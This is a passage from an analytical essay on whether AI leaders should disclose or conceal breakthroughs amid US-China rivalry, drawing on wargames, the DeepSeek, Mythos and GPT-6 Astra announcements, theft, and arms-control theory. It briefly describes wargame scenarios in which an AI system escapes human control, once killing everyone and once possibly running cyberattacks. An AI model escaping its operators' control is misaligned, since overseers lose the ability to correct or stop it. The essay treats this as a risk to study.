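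The same 2025 article describes a game in Paris with 12 players, who were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The teams distrusted one another, and both the American and the Chinese team believed that the first to build AGI would gain enormous power. By 2027 in the game, a series of breakthroughs had brought human-level AI within reach, yet no player spent anything on safety research that turn. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and killed everyone. The article mentions no announcement that set the teams racing, and their distrust and the power they expected from AGI appear to have been enough to do so.

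The link between publication and several teams finishing together is easier to accept. A lagging team normally has to make each advance itself, but it can skip that work if another team publishes the advance. A secret advance helps other teams only if someone steals it.

If several teams finish together, no single team can dictate terms to the rest, which should calm a government that fears domination. But in the race models described earlier, a small gap tempts teams to neglect safety. Having more teams with the final technology also creates more chances for a mistake. If each of these teams has an independent 20% chance of deploying an unsafe system, the chance of at least one unsafe deployment rises from 20% with one team to about 49% (1 − 0.8³) with three.

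### Attacks by the runner-up

A team attacks the front-runner because it is losing and believes that losing will matter. The team can learn from a publication that it is losing, but the publication can also help it catch up. The table separates what a leader reveals from how far ahead it is. Its entries are predictions from the argument so far, not results from the games.

| What the leader does | A rival close behind | A rival far behind |
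|---|---|---|
| Publishes research that others can use | Catches up, so that several teams finish together | Gains ground and has less reason to attack |
| Announces the result but keeps the method | Speeds up, because it could still win | Knows that it is losing and cannot copy the method, so it has the most reason to attack |
| Reveals nothing | Keeps its pace unless it becomes suspicious | Does not know how far behind it is unless it spies |

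Announcing a breakthrough without sharing the method is the most dangerous choice for a leader that is far ahead. In the attack condition, it raises the rival's belief p and leaves the loss L unchanged. Sharing usable research also raises p, but it lowers L. With the invented numbers used earlier, an attack on a proven breakthrough would no longer be worthwhile once L fell below 40.

The attacks in Intelligence Rising are therefore weak evidence against publishing. The attacking teams knew they were behind, but they could have learned this from a publication, from spies or from the leader's open policy actions. To blame publication, an analyst would need to know how each attacker learned of the lead and whether it could have copied the leader's work. The 17 documentation forms are probably too few for that comparison, even if every form recorded both facts.

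Teams also choose what to publish. A front-runner that fears attack will probably hide its best work, so games with a lot of open research may have fewer runaway leaders. Attacks would then be rarer in those games even if publication did nothing to prevent them.

In the Paris game, being behind raised the risk of war even without an announcement. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The Chinese team learned of no American breakthrough from the ban, but it lost one way of catching up. The moderator, not the Chinese team, linked the ban to an invasion, so the example is better evidence of how a facilitator expects a cornered rival to behave than of how players in that position behave.

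### How China's programme became known in Two Moonshots

Every group in RAND's Two Moonshots received the same news of a Chinese programme to reach AGI, which could make the game a cleaner test. But Girven writes that China announced the programme, while Predd and colleagues report that American intelligence discovered it, and the game's value as evidence about announcements depends on which account is correct.

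Both descriptions could be accurate, because the first-turn briefing that Smith and colleagues describe includes public information as well as intelligence, and Beijing may also have made the programme public. But the intelligence version is in the formal record and better fits the players' reported concerns. They questioned whether China could reach AGI in 12 months. If Beijing had announced the programme, they would probably also have asked why it wanted Washington to know, but the report's key takeaways don't include that question.

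The Chinese programme is therefore best treated as a plan that American spies discovered. Nobody in the first turn claimed that China had built anything, so the players were reacting to a rival's intentions and budget.

In the second turn, the American company tells its own government that it has reached AGI. Every group had already heard about the Chinese programme, so the runs cannot show how officials would have treated this claim in calmer times. The company's request for support might have looked like an ordinary appeal for subsidies if the players had not just learned that China planned to spend $200 billion.

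### Judging the claims

The players had to judge two technical claims. The company stated its claim explicitly, while China's was implied by its 12-month plan, which makes sense only if the planners believe that money and effort can produce AGI that quickly.

A player could examine the Chinese timetable by asking what was holding AI developers back. If they lacked money, $200 billion might solve the problem. If they lacked advanced chips or electricity, a large budget would help only as fast as China could obtain them. If they lacked a scientific idea, no budget could guarantee success within a year. The players debated what was slowing AI companies down and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

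TIME reported in 2025 that five American companies were together putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, so a $200 billion programme would match the American effort without clearly exceeding it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times report from May 2026, suggests that the money would still make a difference. In it, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, describes China's leading AI companies as far more financially constrained than their American competitors. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, says there that the heads of China's top laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power. A state programme could provide money immediately, but chips would take longer to supply.

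The American company's claim was easier to check because the government could ask to test the system, which it could not do in Beijing. But the claim was also harder to take at face value, since a company that wants public money benefits from calling its product AGI. Without an agreed definition of AGI, it can do so honestly. Officials would have to decide whether the company's threshold for AGI was the right one, as well as whether the system had crossed it.

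The players concluded that the government needed its own way to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and a framework for working with the companies that build it. This is a sensible response to a claim that nobody in the room can verify, but it is also what we would expect players to recommend after spending two hours unable to verify one.

### Why belief in a first-mover advantage led to aggressive advice

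In Two Moonshots, the players debated whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting first-mover advantage. Their judgments affected how seriously they considered measures that could speed up American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who expected such an advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

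Two officials can agree on every fact about a crisis and still give opposite advice because they disagree about whether the winner's lead would last. Suppose a measure lowers the chance that China builds AGI first by 20 percentage points but raises the chance of war by five points. If a war would do 200 units of harm, the added risk amounts to 10 units on average. If coming second would be a permanent loss, with 100 units of harm, the measure prevents 20 units on average and is worth taking. If China's lead would soon fade and do only 20 units of harm, the measure prevents 4 units on average and is not worth taking.

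An official who is unsure whether the lead would be permanent can use the same numbers. If q is the probability that it would be, the measure saves 4 + 16q on average, which exceeds 10 when q is above 0.375. At q = 0.5, the measure brings an average net gain of 2. The average gain rises to 5 if the official can first find out whether the lead would last and act only if it would. This is a good argument for the capability the players requested, a way for the government to assess quickly whether AGI brings a durable advantage.

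Officials who expect AGI to bring a permanent lead within weeks also cannot wait for a months-long review of whether a claim is true. A false claim of AGI would do the most damage in a government that holds this belief, because officials would take risky measures before anyone had tested the system.

Predd and colleagues found that players who emphasised safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing, while those who thought falling behind China was the greater threat wanted to accelerate American progress or counter China's. It is unclear whether these beliefs caused the players' advice. Someone who already favours confrontation with China may find it convenient to assume that the first mover gains a permanent advantage, and a discussion among 10 to 16 people cannot show which opinion came first.

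American officials have held their own exercises, which, unlike Two Moonshots, played out both sides. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began scenario planning for AGI in 2022. In the White House Situation Room, officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other under different circumstances. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

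Chinese leaders may also care less about being first than the American players did. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and might never do so (CNAS 2026). Its researchers also doubt that building AGI would automatically benefit either country. If China's leaders agree, an American announcement would alarm them less than a comparable Chinese one alarmed the players in Two Moonshots. Three real announcements allow a rough check on how governments respond, although none involved confirmed AGI.

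### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The model performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best, and by DeepSeek's own figures it cost far less to build and run. Until then, many people in Washington had assumed the United States had a comfortable lead in AI.

DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numerical settings that a model acquires in training, so outsiders could run it and measure its performance themselves. They had to take the development cost largely on the company's word, and that claim was more alarming than the performance claim to Americans who had relied on higher spending to stay ahead.

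OpenAI used the release in its lobbying. In March, its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House in a written submission that DeepSeek "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing" and argued for less regulation. Of all the responses, this one has the most direct documented link to the announcement, because OpenAI named DeepSeek as its reason. However, OpenAI had a commercial interest in lighter rules regardless of Chinese competition, so the submission proves that the release was useful to the company but not that it changed the company's views.

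The evidence on government policy is weaker. According to TIME, DeepSeek strengthened the White House's existing belief that it could best beat China by letting American companies move faster. The administration was already recruiting technology officials who considered Biden's rules overbearing. In February, Vice President J. D. Vance argued in Paris against restricting AI development, and in July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged investment in energy and data centres and promised to remove "onerous regulation." Both followed the release, but the administration would probably have deregulated anyway.

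The plan resembled what players in Two Moonshots often recommended, but the officials behind it did not share the players' premise. The plan did not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on it as a White House adviser, told TIME that there was much scepticism inside the administration about recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems would build ever better successors. Believing that the rival was closer than they had thought was evidently enough for officials to respond by accelerating, even without a strong belief in a decisive AGI breakthrough.

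DeepSeek's case also differs from the usual pattern in Intelligence Rising because the company was in second place. A runner-up that publishes does not invite an attack from others trying to catch it, but it does show the leader that the lead is small. US companies and officials responded to DeepSeek by calling for faster AI development.

China's leaders also paid attention. Within weeks, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. In a debate in the newsletter ChinaTalk over whether China is racing to AGI, the believer cites these meetings as serious state recognition. The sceptic accepts that they mean something, but points out that China's policies on general-purpose AI still emphasise uses such as healthcare, government services and autonomous driving. The timing makes it likely that the release led to the meetings, but it is much weaker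 evidence that the release led Beijing to pursue AGI.

### Claude Mythos, April 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that people across industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. They feared it could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. This time the front-runner made the announcement, and American officials responded by exploring talks with the rival.

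The idea of an emergency channel predated Mythos. Xi and Biden both showed interest in it when they met in Woodside, California, in 2023. Talks followed in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan attributes this to Chinese officials' tendency to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing.

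Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that alarm in both capitals over Mythos had led them to quietly discuss reviving the emergency channel before Trump's state visit to China. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication with China on AI like those it already had in other fields. Sullivan, who had left office, thought the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

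This is better evidence of causation than exists for American policy after DeepSeek, because officials named the announcement as their reason and the policy reversed direction. But those officials were unnamed, and the state visit gave them an occasion for diplomacy whatever Anthropic did. The evidence of alarm in Beijing also comes mainly from Americans. Sullivan judged that China's sense of urgency and its stake in the talks had risen. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair," which differs from alarm because people who despair of winning a race may slow down or look for another way to compete.

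Officials may have turned to talks for several reasons. Mythos threatened banks and public services, and criminals or terrorists with a similar model could attack either country. In Root's model, described earlier, conditions for cooperation arise only when both sides face such shared risks. Anthropic had also warned its own government, so officials heard about the danger from the company with the most to gain by praising Mythos. After meeting the heads of large American banks about their vulnerabilities, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent privately recommended government reviews of future models. Technology companies objected, and the White House assured them that any reviews would be voluntary.

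The announcement also let Chinese negotiators argue that American companies were creating the danger and that China, as the country behind, deserved concessions. Remler warned that China had used its position this way before, and American officials came to regret agreements on trade and cybersecurity as a result. People inside Anthropic, which had championed diplomacy, also worried that Beijing might use talks to entangle American companies just as they neared their greatest success. Disclosing a breakthrough may therefore make the leader's rival more willing to negotiate but also more demanding.

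Support for the talks was also narrow, and the rivalry between the two countries continued. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that almost no American policymakers favoured formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. In the same month as the Mythos announcement, a White House office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

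### GPT-6 Astra and the dialogue of September 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. This label is harder to dismiss than a boast because it invites restrictions on the product, but it is also partly an advertisement, since many customers want the most capable model available.

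On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. This came 24 days after OpenAI's statement, but American officials had been exploring such a channel since at least May, before Astra's designation, so the statement cannot have been the origin of the idea. It may have strengthened the case for the dialogue, but the order of events is the only evidence of a connection. The Mythos talks are much more firmly linked to an announcement, because officials gave the model as their reason for the talks.

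A Chinese statement on 26 September called the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The difference in names fits the CNAS finding that Beijing is less preoccupied with AGI than Silicon Valley is, although governments also choose such names for domestic audiences. The difference could matter in a crisis, because officials on one side might use the channel to report a decisive breakthrough while those on the other expected news of a cyberattack or malfunction. The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November.

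## Concealing a breakthrough and being discovered

DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced what they had built. A team in Intelligence Rising can instead keep its research secret, and in two of RAND's scenarios, American intelligence agencies report on Chinese work toward advanced AI. A rival's response to discovering such work depends on how much it has learned, whether it can copy the advance and how close the race is to ending.

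### Why teams hide their work

A company that only wants to stop competitors from copying a breakthrough can keep the method secret and still publicize the results. A team that fears an attack, as front-runners in Intelligence Rising had reason to, has to hide the breakthrough itself, which is harder. It has to disguise its hiring and its use of computing power as well as its research, and other teams competing for the same staff and computing power may notice where they went.

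The facilitators reported that success in secret research often depended on hacking or on resisting hacking. Secrecy in the game therefore takes effort that a team could use elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of effort, its rival will make 5 units of progress, and a theft would wipe out the laboratory's lead. If the laboratory puts everything into research and faces an 80% chance of theft, it builds a lead of 5 but keeps it only one time in five, for an average lead of 1. If it puts 3 units into security and cuts the chance of theft to 30%, its lead is only 2, but the average rises to 1.4. If thieves would succeed against the unprotected laboratory only half the time, putting everything into research would be much better, with an average lead of 2.5.

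A team therefore has to judge how capable its rivals' hackers are before it can decide how valuable secrecy is. Players who treat secrecy as something they can declare at the start of a turn and then forget will tend to overestimate their lead.

### Theft and the late reversal

Theft of models or methods was among the most common events in the games, according to the facilitators, and a late theft could overturn a game. If a team makes one advance per turn, a hack that steals all of its advances after six turns gives its rival six turns of work, while the same hack after the first turn gives only one. A late theft may also leave the victim no turns in which to rebuild its lead.

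Stealing a model's weights lets the thief run the system at once if it has enough computing power, but may teach it little about how to build a better one. A stolen method takes longer to use because the thief must train its own system, but it also helps with the next advance. Near the end of a game, the model should be more useful to steal because there may be no next advance to prepare for.

Theft affects a rival's motive for attack differently from other kinds of spying. If a spy learns only that a breakthrough exists, the rival knows that it is losing and cannot catch up, just as it would if the leader announced the breakthrough without revealing the method. If the spy brings back the breakthrough itself, the rival no longer faces most of the loss it feared. A leader that worries mainly about a preventive attack might therefore be safer after a complete theft than after a partial one.

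The thief may also be the only one who knows that the race is now even. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, described earlier, gives a rough idea of the consequences. If two teams consider defeat as bad as a disaster and the gap between them is 0.3, the leader takes 30% of full precautions. If a theft closes the gap and both teams know it, each undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions. If only the thief knows, the leader stays at 30%, the thief goes just below that and wins, and the chance of disaster is about 70%. In this model, the leader loses the race if the theft goes undetected, but everyone else is worse off if the leader discovers it.

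It is harder to judge how common theft would be outside the game. Facilitators are probably more likely to remember games that a last-minute hack overturned. A session of about four hours also leaves teams little time for the slow work that follows a real theft, such as finding enough computing power to run the model and engineers who understand it. The finding that teams turn to theft so readily deserves more trust than any estimate of how often theft would work, because the players chose to try it, while the facilitators decided whether it succeeded.

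### Why a cyber build-up may be more dangerous than a military one

The facilitators thought military build-up was less destabilising in the games than cyber build-up, and suggested this may be because rivals can see it. This is plausible, since a rival that can count 100 new missiles can prepare for 100, while one that knows only that the number is between 0 and 200 may prepare for 200. If it does, the first side sees a response twice as large as its own build-up and adds more. Khrushchev's missile boasts set off a build-up of this kind because American officials could not see how few missiles he had.

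Other explanations fit the same observation, however, and they predict different things about the games.

| Possible reason | What the games should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Rivals can see military forces | A hidden military build-up alarms rivals as much as a cyber one, and a team that declares its cyber forces alarms them less |
| Teams use cyber forces all the time and seldom go to war | Cyber build-up causes trouble even when everybody knows about it |
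| Cyber forces help a team win the AI race | Military build-up is just as dangerous where it threatens something the race depends on, such as Taiwan's chip factories |
| Facilitators rule more harshly on cyberattacks | The difference shrinks when other people run the game |

The facilitators' reports of theft favour the second and third reasons. Hacking decided whether secret research succeeded, and theft was common, so a team that saw a rival hire hackers had good grounds to expect theft, even if the rival had published its budget. A new aircraft carrier does not threaten laboratories in the same way, since using it to stop a rival's research would mean starting a war.

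The Paris game, in which the moderator warned of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, also supports the third reason. An invasion fleet is highly visible, but it isn't stabilising. Visibility can prevent a country from misjudging a rival's strength, but it doesn't help when the country has judged that strength correctly and dislikes the balance of power.

Visibility probably still has some effect. Cyber skills can be used for both defence and theft, and an outsider can hardly tell which a rival is preparing, whereas a bunker looks different from a bomber. To separate the reasons, the organisers could let teams inspect one another's cyber forces in half of the games and see whether hacking declines, or only suspicion.

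### Discovery through effects: Cyber Surprise

In RAND's Cyber Surprise, American players discover a Chinese system partly because they can no longer see into Chinese networks. As in the rest of the series, they acted as the Principals Committee. The players included RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In March 2026, RAND published its report on six sessions. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the scenario and the players' reactions.

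US intelligence learns that China has developed LING MAO, an AI system that can write code, analyse it and fix its weaknesses. As the system comes online, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks, because the flaws that American spies relied on are being patched faster than ever before. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon, which threatens chip production. The evidence points toward Beijing but is not conclusive.

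The lost access is a stronger sign than the intelligence report alone. A source can be wrong about a laboratory, but spies who keep losing access are observing the system's effects directly. Some of the losses could have other causes. For example, a Chinese agent inside American intelligence might have handed over a list of the flaws it was using. Such a list would not explain repairs to flaws that no American was using, so a government that could check for those repairs would learn a good deal.

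LING MAO's first visible act is defensive. Any government is entitled to repair its own computers, and American agencies urge American companies to do the same. But in what strategists call a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. The dilemma is sharper than usual here because the repairs also remove the means Washington could have used to judge how worried it should be.

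Many players wanted to act before the remaining access disappeared. They argued for sabotaging the rival system or exploiting whatever access was left, and some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to obtain the model itself. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it." They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which some thought justified taking risks despite possible retaliation.

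Their argument is sound for a player who is nearly certain about LING MAO but much weaker for one who is not. Take the invented numbers from the earlier attack condition, in which an attack has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 100 and itself brings a loss of 20. If the probability that the threat is real is 0.5, attacking now gains 5 on average. If the United States instead watched for another week and learned the truth, it could attack only if the threat was real. That would gain 30 half the time, or 15 on average, provided that it still had access. Watching is therefore better if the access has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving the week. If the probability is 0.8, attacking now gains 20 and watching gains at most 24, so the access would need more than an 83% chance of surviving. Two players who agree about how quickly the United States is losing its access could still disagree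 about whether to attack now, because one is more confident that the threat is real.

The players knew too little to settle on any such number. They lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. The second gap is stranger, because Americans had the answer. If an American laboratory already had a system as good as LING MAO, China would have little or no lead, and most of the case for sabotage would disappear. Asking a few companies might have been more useful than another week of espionage, although a company with something to sell or hide might not have answered candidly.

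### When the owner of the system may have lost control

Players also could not tell who had launched the attacks. The Chinese state might have ordered them, an AI system might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might have exploited the confusion. RAND later returned to the second possibility in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026 and includes Cyber Surprise as one of its five scenarios.

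If LING MAO had escaped, Beijing could admit that the system existed, warn other governments and perhaps ask for help, or it could keep quiet and let Washington conclude that China had attacked American banks. An admission would have to be convincing, because a government that had ordered the attack would also want to blame a runaway machine. Beijing might share technical records of the escape or shut down its own data centres, which an attacker would be reluctant to do. If Beijing had kept the system secret, it would have to establish in a single message that LING MAO existed, that it was dangerous and that nobody in Beijing had ordered the attack. Disclosing the system a month earlier would have left only the last two points to prove.

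American sabotage would also have different effects in the three cases. Against a state-run attack, it might work as the players hoped. If a third party were responsible, it would create a second enemy without affecting the first. If the system were out of control, sabotage might destroy the equipment that Chinese engineers needed to contain it. The players did not have to face these consequences because nobody represented Beijing. With a Chinese team in the game, one side could at least have called the other.

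The sessions also cannot show that concealment made the players aggressive. In Two Moonshots, where they heard of a Chinese plan and no harm had yet occurred, some players were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. In Cyber Surprise, by contrast, the Chinese system worked, American banks were under attack, and the spies were losing their access. Any one of these differences might have moved the players toward sabotage. The essay's account is also brief, and words like "many" and "several" give only a rough idea of how many players held each view.

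### What to tell allies

Players in Cyber Surprise repeatedly argued that governments need clearer playbooks before such a crisis, including guidance on coordinating with allies. The American discovery is also a secret, so the United States must decide whether to share it. Allies can protect their own banks and telephone networks only if they know what to expect. But explaining how Washington learned about LING MAO would reveal that American spies had been inside Chinese networks, and Beijing could then search for whatever access remained.

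The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that know the secret. If each has a 3% chance of leaking it, there is about a 14% chance that it gets out when five know and a 60% chance when 30 do. Washington could reduce the risk by warning allies without revealing its source. For example, it could tell an ally's engineers, "Expect attacks on your payment systems this week, and patch these programs first." It would have to disclose more to persuade an ally's leaders to back an act of sabotage, which could bring retaliation on them too.

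### Incomplete intelligence and the temptation to count twice

At the Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 workshop, hosts Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Jennifer Tang first briefed participants on the institute's own research. The teams then had to combine several ambiguous reports about trouble at an American laboratory, foreign interference and Chinese AGI.

A team that receives several reports over time can overestimate its evidence if it doesn't check whether they share a source. If a CIA team thinks there is a 10% chance that China has AGI, and then receives three independent reports, each twice as likely to appear if China has AGI as if it does not, its belief should rise to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. If all three reports come from one intercepted conversation, its belief should stop at 18%. In the earlier example, attacking was the better choice above a belief of 40%, so a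 team that wrongly treated the reports as independent would start a war that its evidence did not justify.

The hints in the workshop could also explain one another. Foreign interference might have caused the trouble at the American laboratory, in which case the trouble would be evidence about the intruder more than about the dangers of AI. Or the laboratory's system might have produced activity that looked foreign. A team that hears about the accident first will probably try to fit the interference into that story, while a team that hears about the interference first may see an attack from the start. The organisers of a future exercise could easily test this by varying the order of the injects.

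Isolating the laboratory's system, protecting infrastructure and asking Beijing a direct question all help whether the cause is an accident, an intruder or a Chinese breakthrough, but sabotage helps in only one of these cases. The institute's account does not show whether people under pressure notice this difference.

### A live rival in Breakwater

RAND designed Breakwater to study preventive attacks directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the questions the game is meant to answer: when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The paper presents its results as "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays. They can guide what later games test, but they should carry less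 weight than the results from the 43 games of Intelligence Rising.

Cyber Surprise mixes together Fearon's two causes of war, private information and the inability to commit to a bargain. A game with a player on each side could separate them. The organisers could have pairs play from the same starting position, with both sides' progress visible in some games and hidden in others. If attacks were about as common in the open games as in the hidden ones, hidden information would not be the main problem, and disclosure would do little to prevent a war. If attacks came mostly in the hidden games, that would be much stronger evidence for openness than the committee exercises can provide.

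### When it pays to reveal a secret capability

A side hiding a breakthrough can also reveal it on purpose. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Green and Austin Long, 2020) examines this choice for clandestine military capabilities, which lose much of their value once an adversary knows about them and can take countermeasures. Concealing such a capability keeps its advantage for a war, while revealing it may deter or intimidate the adversary in peacetime, at the risk that the state can never use it.

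Green and Long argue that whether a state should reveal a secret capability depends mainly on how unique it is and how the adversary is likely to respond. A state can more safely reveal one of several ways to achieve a military effect, but should be reluctant to reveal its only one. It also loses little by revealing a capability if the adversary cannot find an effective countermeasure or would need many years to do so. The evidence for the theory comes from the Cold War, whose archives are now open enough for researchers to reconstruct what officials knew. The theory is less informative about secrets that both sides have kept ever since.

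An AI model meets the first test in an unusual way, because it can produce many capabilities and its owner can reveal some while holding the rest in reserve.

| What the leader reveals | What the rival can do about it | What the leader has left |
|---|---|---|
| One software flaw that the model found | Repair it | The model, which can look for others |
| A result that only a very advanced model could produce | Race, spy or attack, but not undo the result | The method and the model's other uses |
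| The model itself and where it runs | Try to steal or destroy it | Any copies kept elsewhere |

A leader that wants to deter a rival would therefore do best to display a result and conceal how it was produced. The last section identified this combination as the most dangerous when the rival is far behind. The arguments conflict because Green and Long focus mainly on how a state can use its capability, while the attack condition concerns the rival's fear of what comes next. A display of strength deters a rival that thinks it can live with the leader's capability, but it may provoke one that expects the leader to become unbeatable.

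The second test changes more, because a rival can copy a model. If an adversary learns how a state tracks its submarines, it can make them quieter, and the tracking state loses its advantage. If a rival copies a model, both sides have it. The owner must then fear its own capability in the rival's hands as well as the loss of its advantage, and hiding the model again would achieve nothing. Countermeasures also work differently, because a rival can defend against one kind of attack by a model, as LING MAO did for Chinese networks, but cannot easily defend against whatever the model learns to do next.

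Revealing a breakthrough also helps thieves by telling them what to look for. The leader gains from revealing when the political benefit exceeds the added risk of theft multiplied by the damage a theft would do. Suppose the benefit is worth 15 and a theft would do 100 in damage. If an announcement raised the chance of theft from 5% to 40%, the expected damage would rise by 35, and the leader should stay silent. If rival spies were so active that the chance was already 30% and would rise only to 40%, the expected damage would rise by 10, and the leader should reveal the breakthrough. A leader with good security therefore has the most to lose by revealing, and also the most difficulty convincing anyone that it has nothing to hide.

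A leader can also misjudge how well it has kept its secret. In the 1980s an American soldier, James Hall, sold East Germany documents about Canopy Wing, a secret American effort to disrupt Soviet military command in a war. Until investigators caught him in 1988, American planners had reason to count on surprise, while their adversary had the chance to prepare. By Green and Long's criteria, the planners were right to conceal the capability, given what they knew. But a hidden weapon deters nobody, so they were giving up deterrence to protect an advantage that Hall had already compromised.

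## Openness meant to reassure

In Green and Long's account, states reveal a secret capability to deter or frighten an adversary. A leader in an AI race may instead want to reassure its rivals. A rival that cannot see how far a project has progressed, or what it is for, has to prepare for the worst version it thinks plausible, and it may race, steal or attack because of a danger that does not exist. If the rival can see the project, it can prepare for the real one. Openness reassures only when the truth is less frightening than the rival's guess, so its effect depends on what the leader discloses.

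### What a leader could disclose

Revealing a project's limits helps reassure a rival that has overestimated the project. American officials in the late 1950s would have been calmer if they could have counted the Soviet missiles. But a leader with a decisive breakthrough confirms its rival's fear by revealing the breakthrough, so it has to offer some other kind of reassurance.

The leader could disclose its intentions. In the attack condition used earlier, this lowers L, the rival's loss if the leader wins, and attacking a proven breakthrough stops being worthwhile once L falls below 40. Suppose the rival expects to lose 100 to a hostile leader but only 10 to one that leaves the rival's government and territory alone. A promise of restraint then prevents an attack if the rival thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to keep it.

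The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to see such a promise as critical. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which the leader had done strong safety work and a lagging state still started a conflict, because it feared living permanently under its adversary's values. The facilitators concluded that when one AI system is going to dominate, the two sides need an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. They also recognized that enforcing it on the winner would be hard. Developers would have to build safeguards into the AI system itself, and inspectors would have to confirm they were there, which means opening a country's most sensitive technology to its rival.

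Admitting a safety problem can either calm a rival or alarm it. A rival that learns the leader's system is unreliable may conclude that nobody can use it as a weapon yet, and the admission is believable because it embarrasses the company admitting the problem. But the rival may also fear an accident. In Intelligence Rising, careless safety work by one country's leading companies sometimes led the opposing state to attack, most often when two American companies were racing each other and China was falling behind. An admission is therefore more likely to calm a rival if the leader also stops the faulty work or shares a remedy. Teams did not always share remedies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that publishing safety research can reveal insights about capabilities.

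Limits are the easiest kind of disclosure to check. A leader might cap the size of its training runs or keep its system off military networks. A rival does not need to trust the leader if it can monitor these limits and would notice a breach in time to respond.

A leader's conduct also has to match its statements. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that foreign audiences go by actions when actions and words conflict. Reputations change slowly, so even real restraint may improve a rival's opinion only a little. He advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. The American government could follow this advice and still fail to reassure a rival, because companies have more influence than officials over beliefs about AGI. Those companies are looking for investment, so they benefit from making AGI sound powerful.

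### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to arms limits, even ones that are easy to check and would save both sides money, because inspectors would see more than whether a state is complying. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

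In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might build a new weapon, and the other might attack it, build weapons in response or offer it a deal. The deal has to meet two requirements at once, and an example with invented numbers shows how they conflict. A state leading in AI is offered a deal that limits its programme and is worth 30 more to it than no deal. Cheating reduces its payoff by 2 but has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough that would leave it 100 better off than no deal, so the average gain is 18. It loses the deal's benefit of 30 if the breakthrough arrives, because everyone then sees it, or if inspectors catch the cheating first. With a 50% chance of being caught, it loses the deal 60% of the time, and the average loss of 18 cancels the gain. The inspectors therefore need at least a 50% chance of catching it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

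Their security requirement is that inspections must not make the rival prefer an attack to the deal. Suppose the rival would attack if its chance of success rose above 40%. That chance is 20% without inspections, and it rises by 3 points for every 10-point increase in the share of cheating that inspections detect, because inspectors learn where the equipment is and who guards it. Inspections could then detect up to 67% of cheating before an attack became worthwhile, so any detection rate between 50% and 67% would support a deal. If the chance of success rose by 6 points instead of 3, the maximum detection rate would be 33%, below the 50% minimum, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

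In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing useful for an attack, however tempting it is to cheat. The leader can then let inspectors see enough to detect cheating without becoming more vulnerable.

Iraq shows how the trade-off can affect a state that has no active weapons programmes to hide. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his own life. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that he might fear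 for his regime, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

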